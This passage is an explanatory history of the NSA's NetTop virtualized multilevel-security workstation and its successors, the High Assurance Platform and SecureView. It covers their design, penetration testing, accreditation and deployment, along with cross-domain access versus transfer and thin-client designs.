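Analysts still needed to put what they found into their reports, so BoxTop had a special printing mechanism for exporting information. This was the only intended way out of the quarantine, so the design's safety depended on how strictly the mechanism limited what could pass. Meushaw and Simard call the mechanism safe but don't explain how it worked.

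ClearRealm, a related system, was for software that managers wanted to use before anyone had finished reviewing it. It ran the software as a web service between two virtual firewalls. Users could send queries to the software and receive answers, but the software could not start connections to the working network.

### What the designers claimed

NSA's goal was to show that a NetTop offered "the same degree of security as the separate network components that it replaces". It did not claim that NetTop would make Windows secure. Each component was supposed to behave exactly like its physical counterpart, including its bugs. If a virus on the Secret network infects the Secret VM, NetTop has still met its goal, because the virus would have infected a Secret PC as well.

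How hard the goal is to meet depends on the layout NetTop replaces. Cables already connect a separate workstation, encryptor and router, so an attacker who controls the workstation can send packets to the encryptor. NetTop adds the risk of an attack through VMware or the host. Two PCs on physically separate networks have no connection at all. When NetTop replaces them, both security levels are on one computer, and software has to provide the separation that the hardware did.

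In 2000 NSA wrote that it still had to validate the critical point, that VMware and the host could isolate the VMs. In the patent, Meushaw and colleagues simply assert that their invention provides the same level of security as separate components. Ed Bugnion, VMware's research manager, made a similar claim, promising security "comparable to having multiple computers" (Lemos 2001, *NSA attempting to design crack-proof computer*).

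Fred Cohen, whose virus had spread through a multilevel system in 1984, told Lemos that the idea made sense but VMware's technology did not yet offer enough assurance. He approved of Linux as the host because NSA could inspect its source code, unlike that of Windows NT. When VMware (2001) announced a research agreement with NSA that January, VMware's chief scientist said the project would make the isolation between VMs "certifiable".

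The designers also claimed protection against only certain attackers. NetTop had to withstand attacks from the network and from hostile software in the user's VMs, and it had some protection against user mistakes. NSA did not try to stop malicious insiders. A dishonest analyst could leak data by retyping it, as she could with two PCs. She could also tamper with the computer, which would put both levels at risk. Meushaw and Simard describe the clearance rule for NetTop's users as a defense against physical attacks, but the rule gives less protection to a laptop that leaves the building. Disk encryption protects the files if a stranger steals the laptop, but not against the laptop's own user, who has the floppy disk and knows the PIN.

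## What happened when NetTop was tested and deployed?

NSA evaluators tried twice to break the separation between NetTop's virtual machines (VMs) and failed. The agency still took more than three and a half years to approve the system, and approved it only for separating Top Secret from Secret networks. Most of the public information about the tests and the first deployment comes from Meushaw and Simard, who invented NetTop. NSA does not seem to have published the evaluators' reports.

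### Attacking from inside a virtual machine

The first test examined whether VMware and the Linux host could keep the VMs apart, a question NSA had left open in 2000. Seven analysts worked on it for ten weeks, with a little help from VMware's developers. They had full control of one VM and could write any program to try to crash another VM or the host. They managed to crash a VM, but the host and the other VMs kept running. NSA then signed its research agreement with VMware.

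The analysts started from the position of an attacker who had already taken over Windows on one of the networks, so they could spend all their time on VMware. Meushaw and Simard mention only attempts to crash things. They don't say whether the analysts also looked for leaks that would cause no crash, such as a program reading another VM's memory or signaling to it through the shared processor.

### Fifteen interns and two networks

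In the summer of 2001 NSA tested NetTop with network connections, which the first test had left out. NSA wanted to know whether an attacker on a network could do anything to a NetTop that he could not do to separate PCs. Fifteen network security specialists did the testing over twelve weeks, under an experienced evaluator, as the final project of an NSA intern program. They tested the "virtual KVM switch" layout with two networks.

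The interns wanted to prove the design wrong, and some expected to find "holes big enough to drive a truck through". The host's SELinux policy was so strict that they asked for a looser one to get a first foothold. Meushaw and Simard don't say whether NSA agreed. If it did, the result is more impressive, because the interns attacked a weaker system than users would receive. Otherwise, they may have spent much of their time on the outer defenses and learned less about what happens once an attacker is past them.

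The interns listed some possible improvements, and some issues that could come up over the life of a deployed system, but no "show-stopping" flaw. The phrase comes from NetTop's inventors, who don't describe the lesser problems, so outsiders cannot judge how serious a flaw had to be to count as show-stopping.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack would have proved that NetTop had a flaw, but a failed one shows only that these evaluators did not find one in the time they had. The harder a flaw would be to find, the weaker this evidence is that NetTop has none.

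If everyone worked full time, the two groups spent 7 × 10 + 15 × 12 = 250 person-weeks. Suppose NetTop had a flaw that one person had a chance p of finding in a week. The chance that everyone missed it is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. If p is 1%, this is about 8%, so the evaluators would probably have found the flaw, but if p is 0.1%, it is about 78%, so they would probably have missed it. The tests were less likely to find a flaw than these figures imply, because the two groups attacked different setups and some flaws would have been visible to only one of them. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than 250 person-weeks on the search.

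The tests also covered particular versions of VMware and Linux, and the new code in later versions may have new flaws. By 2008 outside researchers had found weaknesses in VMware's software, but Meushaw and Simard report that NetTop had so far withstood attempts to exploit them. They credit the SELinux policy and the tightly restricted host as well as VMware itself. They don't claim that this rules out future problems, and they rely on government analysts to keep reviewing the system.

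### Why NSA allowed only adjacent levels

The Information Assurance Directorate (IAD), the part of NSA that develops security products for the government, had little interest in NetTop at first. It regarded NetTop as less trustworthy than the products it normally built or endorsed. In July 2001 the Advisory Board recommended that the IAD set up an office to manage NetTop products, and the IAD responded with studies of the design, the business plan and the total cost of ownership.

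The resulting plan was narrower than the prototypes, keeping only the simple layout that the interns were testing. It also limited a NetTop to connecting networks at adjacent levels, such as Top Secret and Secret, and did not let users move data between them. IAD managers met on September 10, 2001 to decide whether to go ahead, but could not agree.

Soon afterwards the IAD asked the interns whether NetTop was good enough for a military headquarters. They thought it was good enough to separate adjacent levels, but were reluctant to recommend it without qualification for computers that were also connected to an Unclassified network.

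Meushaw and Simard don't explain the reasoning, but it probably depends on who can attack. On a computer connected only to Top Secret and Secret networks, an attacker first has to get a program onto the Secret network, where every user has a clearance. If the computer also has an Unclassified VM, anyone who can e-mail its user can try, so the same flaw in VMware is much easier to exploit. The old Orange Book guidance followed similar logic.

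The ban on moving data between security levels kept NetTop simple to evaluate. Allowing transfers would have required a trusted program to decide which documents could cross, and the evaluators would have had to check that program too.

The restrictions removed much of NetTop's original appeal. An analyst who used Top Secret, Secret and Unclassified networks could replace two of her three PCs with a NetTop, but still needed a separate PC for the Unclassified network. In an office of 100 such analysts, the number of PCs would fall from 300 to 200, rather than 100.

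### Six networks on one desk at Central Command

The September 11 attacks came the day after the IAD's inconclusive meeting. US Central Command (CENTCOM) led the military response, and an IAD representative who visited its crowded headquarters suggested NetTop as a way to cut the number of computers. IAD management agreed and, because the need was urgent, had the research group that invented NetTop build and deliver the machines.

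The researchers called CENTCOM's version CenTop. They redesigned the interface so that it looked like an ordinary Windows workstation and hid most signs of Linux. A user could work on six networks at once across two monitors, and each VM ran CENTCOM's standard set of Windows software. CenTop therefore reduced the number of computers, but each desk still had six Windows installations to maintain.

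NetTop also slowed Windows down. Washington Technology's *Virtual vaults* (2002) describes a comparison by Air Force captain Jordan Cochran in which Windows NT ran at about 80% of its normal speed under NetTop. The comparison does not show how much slower a machine becomes when six VMs are busy at the same time.

CENTCOM's users liked the system, according to Meushaw and Simard, but its administrators were less enthusiastic. NSA had not arranged round-the-clock support, and by the time it did, the deployment had made a bad impression. The early version also handled central audit records and remote configuration poorly, whereas administrators already had tools and habits for doing both with separate PCs.

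The best-known failure began when Windows crashed in one of the VMs and showed its blue error screen. The veteran operator pressed the reset button, as he would have on any PC. That restarted the physical computer and every VM on every network, which left a messy cleanup. The inventors write that they should have expected this and made sure that only the crashed VM restarted.

The incident did not leak any data, but it shows a drawback of replacing six PCs with one NetTop. A user who resets one of six PCs can keep working on the other five, while a broken power supply or a host crash on a NetTop stops work on all six networks. When NSA compared NetTop with separate machines, and in its two evaluations, it looked mainly at whether NetTop kept data apart.

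Meushaw and Simard blame most of the trouble on how they introduced the system, not on its design. They regret that they did not find a senior supporter at CENTCOM or win over its IT support groups beforehand. Later commercial versions fixed the reset problem and many others.

CENTCOM's need to share information with changing groups of partners led to another experiment. The tested version of NetTop was as rigid as the separate PCs, because an administrator had to set up each VM and its network in advance. In 2003 the researchers demonstrated a system that let an ordinary analyst create a private workgroup within minutes. The analyst chose the members, the security level, the operating system and the programs, and a central server sent each member a suitable VM and connected them. This was a proof of concept, and the inventors don't report that anyone put it into regular use.

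### Two rounds of approval

As the first phase of the war ended, the pressure to get NetTop into CENTCOM eased and the paperwork slowed. NSA evaluated NetTop again, this time in the CENTCOM version, and took more than 18 months to reach a formal decision. The director of the IAD then approved NetTop for classified use, but only to separate Top Secret from Secret networks.

This approval did not cover the intelligence agencies. Before they could use NetTop, it had to be accredited under separate rules, Director of Central Intelligence Directive (DCID) 6/3. In accreditation, an official formally accepts the risk of using a system in a given place. The criteria in DCID 6/3 did not fit a computer that ran several operating systems at once. The accrediting officials had never seen such a system, so the NetTop team had to explain the design from the beginning.

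The officials also usually consulted one another before deciding, because if one agency's NetTop let an attacker onto a shared network such as JWICS, every other agency on that network would be exposed. The process was slow, but the team eventually succeeded, and agencies adopted NetTop over the next five years.

Route Fifty's *NSA develops cross-domain for the masses* describes the approval process and NetTop's status in 2007. In certification, NSA teams documented a product's strengths and weaknesses. In accreditation, officials weighed those weaknesses against the product's intended use, and a committee of generals and admirals gave the final approval. The two commercial versions of NetTop already had approval for Top Secret and lower networks at places such as an intelligence agency's headquarters, where everyone has a high clearance. An intelligence specialist described this as use in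 "low-risk environments by highly trusted users". Under limited conditions, agencies could also use them to view data on Secret and lower networks, which appears to go further than the IAD's first approval.

Both versions were on the government's baseline list of cross-domain solutions. The list had about 14 entries: about five let users view data at several security levels, and nine moved data between levels. Officials expected that by the end of 2007 NetTop would also be approved to move data, and for use in riskier places closer to the battlefield. That would have ended one of the IAD's original restrictions. It also fits Karger's prediction that NetTop's users would soon want to transfer files between its environments. Meushaw and Simard, writing in 2008, mention no such approval.

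The approvals also undercut one of NetTop's technical selling points. Its inventors argued that because each component had its own VM, an agency could replace an ordinary component without a long new review of the parts that security depended on. But Ed Hammersla, chief operating officer of one of the vendors, told Route Fifty that officials approved particular versions for particular purposes and places. Aileen Black, a VMware sales executive, said in *No Secret* (Needle, 2007) that NetTop was fairly static and needed a lengthy re-approval whenever something changed. Black was promoting its successor, so she had a reason to stress the problem, but her account agrees with Hammersla's.

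### Two licences and no mass market

NSA did not want to manufacture NetTop itself. The inventors hoped that private companies would buy it in large numbers, which would bring the price down for the government as well.

They therefore applied for a patent and, unusually for NSA, a trademark on the name. NSA had learned about trademarks from the Fortezza encryption card, which it had to rename from Tessera because somebody had failed to file for the trademark.

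The first partner was Compaq, whose merger with Hewlett-Packard (HP) interrupted the licensing talks. HP signed a licence in November 2002, almost two years after the talks began. After two more years of talks with possible partners, the second licence went to Trusted Computer Solutions (TCS), a much smaller company with long experience of government accreditation.

Early press coverage shared the inventors' optimism. In 2002 Washington Technology suggested that NetTop could serve GovNet, a proposed secure network for the whole government, without the purchase of separate computers. It also reported that the integrator WestCam had arrived at a similar design. Mark Westerman, a WestCam consultant, said the company had been using VMware on a different operating system to combine workstations for NASA. That system was not working well, and he switched to SELinux after VMware showed him NetTop.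 Other organizations evidently had the same problem, though WestCam's customer was also a government agency.

TCS's first NetTop product ran on ordinary PCs. In November 2005 the company announced a second version, NetTop2, for thin clients. Nextgov's *TCS debuts thin-client SecureOffice solution* (2005) explains that thin clients were cheaper because they had no hard drives and usually had slower processors. TCS ran the software on IBM servers, and each user had a small Wyse terminal. No data remained on the terminal for a thief to take, and administrators no longer had to maintain a full NetTop on each desk. But users now reached every network through the server, so a flaw in it could affect many of them at once.

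LinuxDevices' *Linux thin-client server OS undergoes EAL4 evaluation, pilot testing* (2005) reports that TCS had submitted the product for Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4. The evaluation covered three sets of requirements that DCID 6/3 mandated, including one for systems that label data by level. EAL4 was below the usual threshold for high assurance.

The one customer known by name is the Coast Guard's intelligence program. It had begun to use NetTop2 thin clients to reach JWICS, a Top Secret network, and SIPRNET, a Secret network, from one desktop, according to a TCS press release reproduced in a December 2006 blog post, *Trusted Computer Solutions’ Cross Domain Linux Product Now Part of Accredited System* (yuyat, 2006). The IAD had approved this pairing.

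Meushaw and Simard report that "several thousands" of NetTops were in daily use across the intelligence agencies by 2008. They call this a major disappointment because they had expected to reach customers within three to five years of 2000. They could not tell whether companies outside government had no interest or nobody had marketed the product to them properly. NetTop's two licensees sold mainly to defense and intelligence customers and earned most of their money from services, so they had little reason to cut its price.

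NSA was not a strong customer either. It had outsourced its IT support to a group of companies, and NetTop did not fit the terms of their contract. IAD staff were used to large development contracts under the federal purchasing rules, and saw little value in patents, licences and trademarks. They were also used to encryption devices that could stay in service for more than 20 years, while NetTop depended on commercial software that changed constantly.

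### Did NetTop lower the bar?

Much of the criticism came from people who had built or endorsed high-assurance products. They objected to Linux as the host, and some feared that NetTop would take customers away from those products. NetTop's inventors replied that the host was restricted, and argued that most users had already chosen Windows over high-assurance systems, so there were few customers to take. They also thought NetTop could bring users back to stronger products, since an agency could later replace the host, or a hidden component such as the encryptor, with something better. They discussed this with several makers of high-assurance operating systems, but the talks failed because the companies worried about the effect on their own products.

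Other critics distrusted virtualization itself. Desktop virtualization was new to most accreditors in 2000, and Meushaw and Simard attribute much of the early suspicion to unfamiliarity. Security professionals outside government raised similar worries later in the decade, after companies had widely adopted VMware. The inventors answer that virtualization can be used well or badly and that NetTop used it well.

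Karger (2009) objects in *Securing Virtual Machine Monitors* even though he knows the technology, having helped to design high-security hypervisors. He cites a survey of business technology staff in which 55% thought a system in a VM was as safe as one on a physical server, and another 20% thought it safer. He names NSA's 2000 article on NetTop as one of the papers that encouraged such views, and argues that they are wrong because the security of a system in a VM depends on the hypervisor working correctly as well as the operating system.

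Suppose an attacker has a chance p of finding a usable flaw in the operating system and an independent chance q of finding one in the hypervisor. His chance of success is p on a dedicated computer, but on a VM it is p + q − pq, which is never less than p. If p is 10% and q is 2%, his chance rises from 10% to 11.8%. A small, simple hypervisor can keep q low, but Karger thought modern hypervisors were much larger than necessary. He said the only one evaluated at Common Criteria EAL5 or higher was PR/SM, which his employer, IBM, sold for its mainframes.

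The disagreement is largely about what NetTop replaces. NetTop improves on a laptop with encryption software inside Windows, but Karger's argument applies in full where NetTop replaces PCs on separate networks. The best-documented deployments, at CENTCOM and the Coast Guard, were meant to replace several PCs on a desk, so his comparison fits them. For those deployments, the inventors can defend NetTop only by pointing to lower costs, less clutter and the low risk of the places where it ran.

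Karger had also written in 2005 that extra PCs had become so cheap that the cost and complexity of a hypervisor were hard to justify on a desktop. He acknowledged that some defense staff had to find room for four or five machines, and called NetTop viable for users who did not need to share data between levels.

### After 2008

In 2008, eight years after the first prototype, NSA was considering a large deployment of NetTop technology in its own upgraded infrastructure. It was already paying for a successor, the High Assurance Platform, with General Dynamics as the main contractor and VMware as a subcontractor. Little has been published since then about how many NetTops remained in use or when agencies retired them.

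## How does SecureView separate levels on one computer?

SecureView is a workstation from the Air Force Research Laboratory that runs one virtual machine (VM) per network, as NetTop did. It replaces NetTop's Linux host and VMware with Xen, a type 1 hypervisor. It also checks its own software every time it starts and runs the network drivers in their own VM. NSA had worked towards some of these changes in an earlier project, the High Assurance Platform (HAP).

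### The High Assurance Platform

NSA awarded General Dynamics the first HAP contract, worth $17.3 million, in 2006, and later paid IBM $9.4 million to help with a second version. Don Simard, one of NetTop's inventors, told Washington Technology (*Secret sharers gain security, time*, 2008) that HAP "essentially became NetTop on a modern platform". General Dynamics kept VMware as the hypervisor (VMware, 2007) and Linux as the host.

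HAP mainly added security hardware that PC makers had begun to include in their computers. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys and a record of the software that has started on the computer. Intel's TXT feature lets the processor start a hypervisor from a known state. VT-d is Intel's I/O memory management unit.

HAP used the TPM to keep altered computers off the network. When an agency added a workstation, it measured the machine's software and settings and stored the results on a separate server. A measurement is a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file it comes from. Each time the workstation started, it measured itself again, and the server compared the new hashes with the stored ones before letting the workstation connect. This check, called remote attestation, addressed a gap in NetTop, whose protections began only after the BIOS had handed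 control to Linux.

HAP's first two releases fell short of the plans for separation. Ferguson (2007), in *Its No Secret*, reported that VMware expected one HAP workstation to run up to six VMs, from Unclassified to Top Secret. The first release supported three and needed a separate cable for each network. NSA engineer Dobry (2009), in the presentation *High Assurance Platform (HAP)*, reported that the second release could combine only Top Secret with Secret, or Secret with Unclassified. NSA had put the same kind of limit on NetTop. The second release also added separate encryptor and router VMs so that several networks could share one network card, as in NetTop's first prototype in 2000.

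Dark Reading's *NSA Winds Down Secure Virtualization Platform Development* describes how the project ended. General Dynamics and the government spent 18 months on certification and accreditation, by which time the workstation's parts were a generation old. Some machines in early tests took 40 minutes to start. Neil Kittleson, who managed the work at NSA, said it was also hard to be confident that no data leaked between VMs.

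Dobry's plans for a third release included a type 1 hypervisor and a host split into smaller parts. NSA cancelled that release because vendors had started to sell similar combinations of features. Some military users kept their HAP workstations, and NSA offered the source code to other organizations. By then the Air Force was already building a workstation with both features Dobry had planned.

### What the intelligence agencies asked for

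The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gave the Air Force Research Laboratory the job in 2010. John Woodruff, a program manager at the laboratory, said in Route Fifty's *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data* that it was "not unusual at all" to find an analyst with six to eight computers, each on a different network.

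The Air Force Research Laboratory's *SecureView Overview* (2013) lists SecureView's requirements. The workstation had to have "zero tolerance" for data exfiltration (data leaving its network without permission). It had to run demanding applications, such as video and 3D graphics, and have little effect on the agency's existing systems. Staff had to be able to set up an analyst's machine within four hours, and the laboratory had to deliver the system in under ten months.

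The graphics requirement favored running each VM on the analyst's own PC, because a thin client receives its picture over the network, which can be slow for video when many people are connected. The laboratory compared more than a dozen products over six months and chose Citrix's XenClient, a version of Xen for desktop and laptop computers.

Citrix and the laboratory then hardened it into a new product, XenClient XT. They began working together, along with Intel, in early 2010, and Citrix released XenClient XT in May 2011. The project missed its ten-month deadline unless the ten months started well after the partnership did.

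NSA had avoided using a type 1 hypervisor for NetTop because of the need to keep up with new PC hardware. The laboratory took on this work but supported only a few computers. Its 2013 list had 12 models, all with Intel's vPro features, though it expected that almost any vPro machine with Intel graphics could work. *SecureView*, a page of technical notes by an outside researcher, points out that the short list lets the team make sure someone has audited the firmware of every model.

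### Trusted boot, step by step

SecureView measures the hypervisor before running it. Persaud (2017), in *Measured Launch, SRTM and DRTM*, documents the process for OpenXT, the open-source version of XenClient XT. In outline, the computer starts as follows:

1. The firmware starts a boot program, which loads Xen and a Linux kernel into memory but does not run them yet. The TPM receives measurements of the firmware, its settings and the boot program.
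2. A small program called tboot uses TXT to put the processor into a known state.
3. Tboot measures Xen, Xen's security policy and the Linux kernel, and then starts Xen.
4. Xen starts the control domain, a privileged Linux VM. The system also measures the read-only disks of the control domain and the network VM.
5. The TPM compares the record with the one from installation. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts SecureView's configuration and service VMs.
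6. The user can now start Windows.

The TPM combines the measurements into a running record R. For each new measurement m, it replaces R with H(R ‖ m), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If someone changes one byte of Xen, the final value of R will be different and the key will stay locked.

SecureView's check runs only at startup and covers only the measured parts, so Route Fifty's reviewer overstated its protection in concluding that any modification by a hacker would stop the system from starting. If the approved version of Xen has a bug, it still passes the check, and an attacker can exploit the bug after startup without changing anything on the disk. Some firmware, called System Management Mode code, keeps running beneath the hypervisor after the check. The laboratory worked with Intel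 on a specification for a monitor to confine that code.

Legitimate updates also change the measurements. In 2017 OpenXT added a way to calculate the new values in advance, so that a computer could install an update and restart unattended. An OpenXT computer could refuse to unlock itself, but Persaud still listed attestation, the remote check that HAP's server performed, as future work.

### The control domain and its helpers

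Xen leaves the drivers for most hardware to the control domain, called dom0, which is the first VM it starts and the one that creates the others. In an ordinary Xen system, dom0 usually drives the network card as well, so a malformed packet that exploits a bug in the driver could give an attacker control of the most powerful VM on the computer.

The designers assumed that attackers would take over the Windows VMs and tried to limit what they could reach from there. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, XenClient XT differs from XenClient in several ways:

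- The network drivers run in a service VM, a small VM that does one job and has no user. VT-d restricts the network card to that VM's memory.
- Other functions have also moved out of dom0 into service VMs with fewer privileges, and the connections between the parts are narrower.
- SELinux applies a mandatory policy inside dom0 and the service VMs.
- Xen Security Modules, an NSA addition to Xen, applies a policy to the hypervisor, including which VMs may exchange information.

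Each encryptor also has its own VM, as in NetTop. The contractor Assured Information Security (AIS) wrote it, and AIS's *SecureView* calls it the company's first code for the laboratory.

A separate service VM draws the user interface. Route Fifty tested a notebook with four networks. A video and a 3D presentation played in background windows while the user typed in a simulated Top Secret document. The background windows showed copies of the pixels that the other VMs had drawn, and the reviewer could not copy text from one network to another.

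Version 2.0 put a colored border around each window to show its level. An optional keyboard changed color to match the VM receiving the keystrokes. The colors help with the labeling problem that NSA left open in 2000, but an analyst can still ignore them and type into the wrong window.

The laboratory also showed another company's e-mail program, which displays mail from every network in one list. The program moves only "metadata" between networks to build the list, but an agency that installs it no longer keeps its levels completely separate.

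### One card per network or one cable for all

SecureView can connect to its networks in two ways. One uses a computer with several network ports, as SecureView's chief engineer David DeProspero describes in AFCEA's *A TITAN Set of Solutions*. Staff plug a cable from each network into its own port, and SecureView sends the traffic to the right VM. If one network VM handled both the Secret and Unclassified network cards, an attacker who controlled it could connect the two networks, so the levels need separate network VMs. The laboratory's 2013 diagram shows more than one network VM.

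The alternative is to send everything over one cable through encrypted tunnels. Suppose an analyst at home opens a file on SIPRNet, the Secret network:

1. Her Secret Windows VM sends the request to an encryptor VM.
2. The encryptor wraps the request in a first layer of encryption, and a second encryptor adds another.
3. The network VM sends the result over her home Internet connection.
4. Equipment at the other end removes both layers and passes the request to SIPRNet.

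The two encryption layers come from NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program, which lets agencies protect classified traffic with commercial encryption products. An attacker on the Internet has to break both. SecureView uses only one layer when it carries a lower network over a higher one, such as SIPRNet over the Top Secret network JWICS. DeProspero says this arrangement needs much less hardware.

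With one layer of encryption per sensitive network, SecureView needs as many VMs as NetTop's shared-line design, 2s + u + 1 for s sensitive and u non-sensitive networks, plus dom0 and the other service VMs. If each of two encryption layers has its own VM, the formula becomes 3s + u + 1. A computer for Secret, Top Secret and the Internet then needs eight VMs instead of six, before counting dom0 and the other service VMs. The extra encryptors are small, and the Windows VMs take most of the memory. Woodruff typically assigned two to three gigabytes per network, so an analyst with six networks needed 12 to 18 gigabytes.

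### If one part fails

SecureView confines some attacks that would have exposed every level on a NetTop:

| Part the attacker controls | NetTop | SecureView |
|---|---|---|
| Windows in one VM | Exposes that VM's level | The same |
| Encryptor VM | Exposes one network's traffic and keys | The same for the inner encryptor; an outer one handles only encrypted packets |
| Network card or driver | Can expose every level, because the driver is in the Linux host | Exposes the network VM, which handles only encrypted packets from classified networks that use tunnels |
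| Linux host or control domain | Exposes every level | The same |
| Hypervisor | Exposes every level | The same |
| Firmware, altered while the computer is off | Can expose every level | The computer refuses to unlock if the measurement has changed |

The biggest gain is in the third row. Anyone who can send packets to the computer can try to attack its network driver, but on SecureView an attacker who succeeds must still break out of the network VM to reach the other levels, through a flaw in Xen or in the few services that dom0 offers that VM.

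Dom0 remains a weak point because it still contains a full Linux kernel. The technical notes page *SecureView* mentions an NSA project to replace that kernel with a much smaller one that would only set up the other VMs and give each fixed resources. This would remove Linux from the trusted computing base. Academic researchers proposed splitting up dom0 as early as 2008.

A hypervisor flaw is as serious on SecureView as on NetTop, so Karger's objection still applies when SecureView replaces PCs on separate networks.

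### Two meanings of MILS

The laboratory calls SecureView a Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) workstation. The term also refers to a stricter kind of system built on a separation kernel, a small program that divides a computer into partitions and allows only approved communication between them. John Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981. Developers keep it small so that evaluators can analyze it thoroughly, in part with mathematical methods. Encryptors and guards run in their own partitions, where evaluators can examine them separately. Manufacturers have used these kernels in embedded systems such as aircraft computers.

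In June 2007 the US government adopted a protection profile, a set of requirements that products must meet, for separation kernels. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) calls it the first profile for high-robustness products that the government had sanctioned. sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* lists its level as EAL6, where Karger thought the term "high assurance" began to apply. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B completed its evaluation against the profile in April 2008, according to CCEVS's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*.

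The government withdrew the profile in September 2011. NSA had reported difficulties with evaluations under it, including with assurance maintenance, which keeps an evaluation valid as a product changes. In Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), a spokesman for SYSGO, which sells a competing kernel, instead attributed the withdrawal to the evaluation authority's view that protection profiles were inadequate at EAL5 and above, where each system's environment matters.

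Meushaw and Simard accepted in 2008 that separation kernels isolated their partitions very strongly. But the kernels could not run Windows or other existing operating systems, so they were less useful to ordinary office users. This may have been a limit of the products of the time, since newer processors have features, such as Intel's VT-x, that help a small hypervisor run an unmodified operating system.

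SecureView is laid out much like a separation kernel system, with separate compartments and a policy that controls the connections between them, but the evidence for its security is different. The laboratory chose Xen partly because it had hundreds of developers and more than 25,000 code submissions in version 4.0. Anyone trying to analyze every line of a separation kernel would find that rate of change unmanageable. The MILS label therefore describes how SecureView arranges its parts and doesn't imply that anyone has analyzed Xen to the standard of the 2007 profile.

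### Approval for wider use

SecureView received its first authority to operate, the formal permission that follows accreditation, in August 2011. Evaluators had assessed it against NIST's catalog of security controls and rated it high for confidentiality and integrity and medium for availability. In April 2013 the Defense Intelligence Agency approved version 1.2 for networks at Top Secret and below. Two days later SecureView joined the government's baseline list of cross-domain solutions.

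Approval for the lower networks took longer. Tests for connecting SIPRNet and the Unclassified network NIPRNet on one computer started in September 2013, with version 2.0. NSA's interns had hesitated to recommend NetTop for this riskier kind of use. In an account from about 2025, DeProspero describes NIPRNet and SIPRNet side by side as routine.

To keep SecureView approved, the laboratory develops new versions that meet the new requirements NSA issues for cross-domain systems through a program called "Raise the Bar". AIS, SecureView's prime contractor, says it is one of only two products in the world that NSA has certified for access to multiple independent levels. AIS has a commercial interest in this claim and does not name the other product.

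### Who uses SecureView

SecureView had more than 16,000 users across the federal government by August 2022, twice as many as in 2017, according to *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government* (Wetsig, 2022). NetTop had reached "several thousands" of machines after eight years. *SecureView* (Adam), a post published on the AIS blog after January 2025, reports over 18,000 workstations at more than 85 sites. The growth rate can't be calculated from the two SecureView totals because the first is for users and the second is for workstations.

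Some sites connect a single workstation to more than 30 networks. At Woodruff's two gigabytes each, 30 full Windows VMs would need at least 60 gigabytes of memory. Such sites probably rely on lighter VMs that only display a session from a server. SecureView 2.0 included a Linux-based VM of this kind. It keeps no data, and all its copies share one read-only disk image.

Remote work became SecureView's most popular use during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) DeviceOne SecureView* describes a version that lets staff reach classified networks from home. For SIPRNet, the desktop, applications and files stay on servers in a SIPRNet data center, so a stolen laptop holds much less data than the original NetTop laptop did. The laboratory has also tested SecureView with augmented-reality glasses instead of a monitor. Security officials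 told DeProspero's team that removing the monitor was a first step towards using very highly classified networks outside the rooms built for them.

### From a Citrix product to government software

In 2013 Citrix sold and supported XenClient XT. Its code became open source in June 2014 as OpenXT, a toolkit for building similar systems, which can combine open and proprietary parts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *SecureView* (2022) describes SecureView as government off-the-shelf technology, which keeps agencies from depending on a single vendor. NSA, by contrast, had hoped that companies would take over the technology in NetTop and HAP and sell it widely.

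The government now pays for most of the upkeep through one contractor, Assured Information Security (AIS). AIS won the work in 2019, and the Air Force had committed about $99.6 million under that contract by January 2025, when AIS beat two other bidders for a new one. The new contract is worth up to $300 million over ten years, according to Washington Technology's *Assured Information Security wins $300M Air Force recompete* (2025).

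The ceiling is higher than the amount the Air Force has agreed to spend. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract data, lists a first order for SecureView support worth up to $48.8 million, but $40.7 million of it was still unfunded when the order ended. A second order, from July 2025, is worth up to $95.2 million and covers deploying and maintaining cross-domain access systems. In August 2026 the laboratory was still offering SecureView to agencies, with a server for managing workstations remotely and a feature that shows windows from several networks on one desktop.

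## How do people read and move data across separate levels?

An analyst with a SecureView workstation can have a Secret report and an Unclassified web page open side by side, but she cannot copy a paragraph from one to the other. US policy distinguishes access from transfer. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) defines an access solution as one that lets a person use computers, programs or data at different levels from a single device "without any transfer" between them. A transfer solution enforces the rules for moving data from a system at one level to a system at another.

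An access system such as NetTop or SecureView only has to keep the levels apart, while a transfer system also has to check whether each piece of data may cross between them.

### Thin clients

With thin clients, each level has its own servers, which run Windows and the applications, and the user's terminal exchanges only keystrokes, mouse movements and pictures with them. Suppose the analyst types a letter in her Secret report:

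1. The terminal sends the keystroke to a connecting server, which has a link to each network.
2. The connecting server passes the keystroke to her session on the Secret network.
3. The word processor there adds the letter, and the Secret server sends back the pixels that changed.
4. The terminal redraws that part of the Secret window.

The report never leaves the Secret network. The connecting server handles traffic from every level, so it is part of the trusted computing base. In NetTop2, that server ran SELinux. LinuxDevices reports that Trusted Computer Solutions was working with Red Hat and IBM to put the security features it needed into Red Hat's standard Linux. The successor, Trusted Thin Client, ran on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, configured to label data by level.

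Graphics are harder to transmit. A screen of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes at three bytes per pixel. Typing a letter changes only a few hundred pixels, but full-screen video at 30 frames a second would need about 1.5 gigabits per second before compression. Compression greatly reduces the data rate but takes processor time on the server and can blur the picture.

| | Thin client | Virtual machines on the user's PC |
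|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory load | Mostly on the servers | On the PC, which needs memory for every network |
| Video and 3D graphics | Limited by the network and the servers | Can use the PC's own graphics hardware |
| Network failure | The user loses her sessions | She can keep working on files stored on the PC |
| Stolen machine | Holds little or no data | Holds the disks of several levels, usually encrypted |
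| Flaw in the software that separates the levels | Can affect every user of the connecting server | Affects one PC at a time, though an attacker can repeat the attack |

An agency can also combine the two designs. In 2000 NSA suggested making NetTop's Windows virtual machine (VM) a "display only" thin client, with all classified files on a remote server. SecureView later included a thin-client VM.

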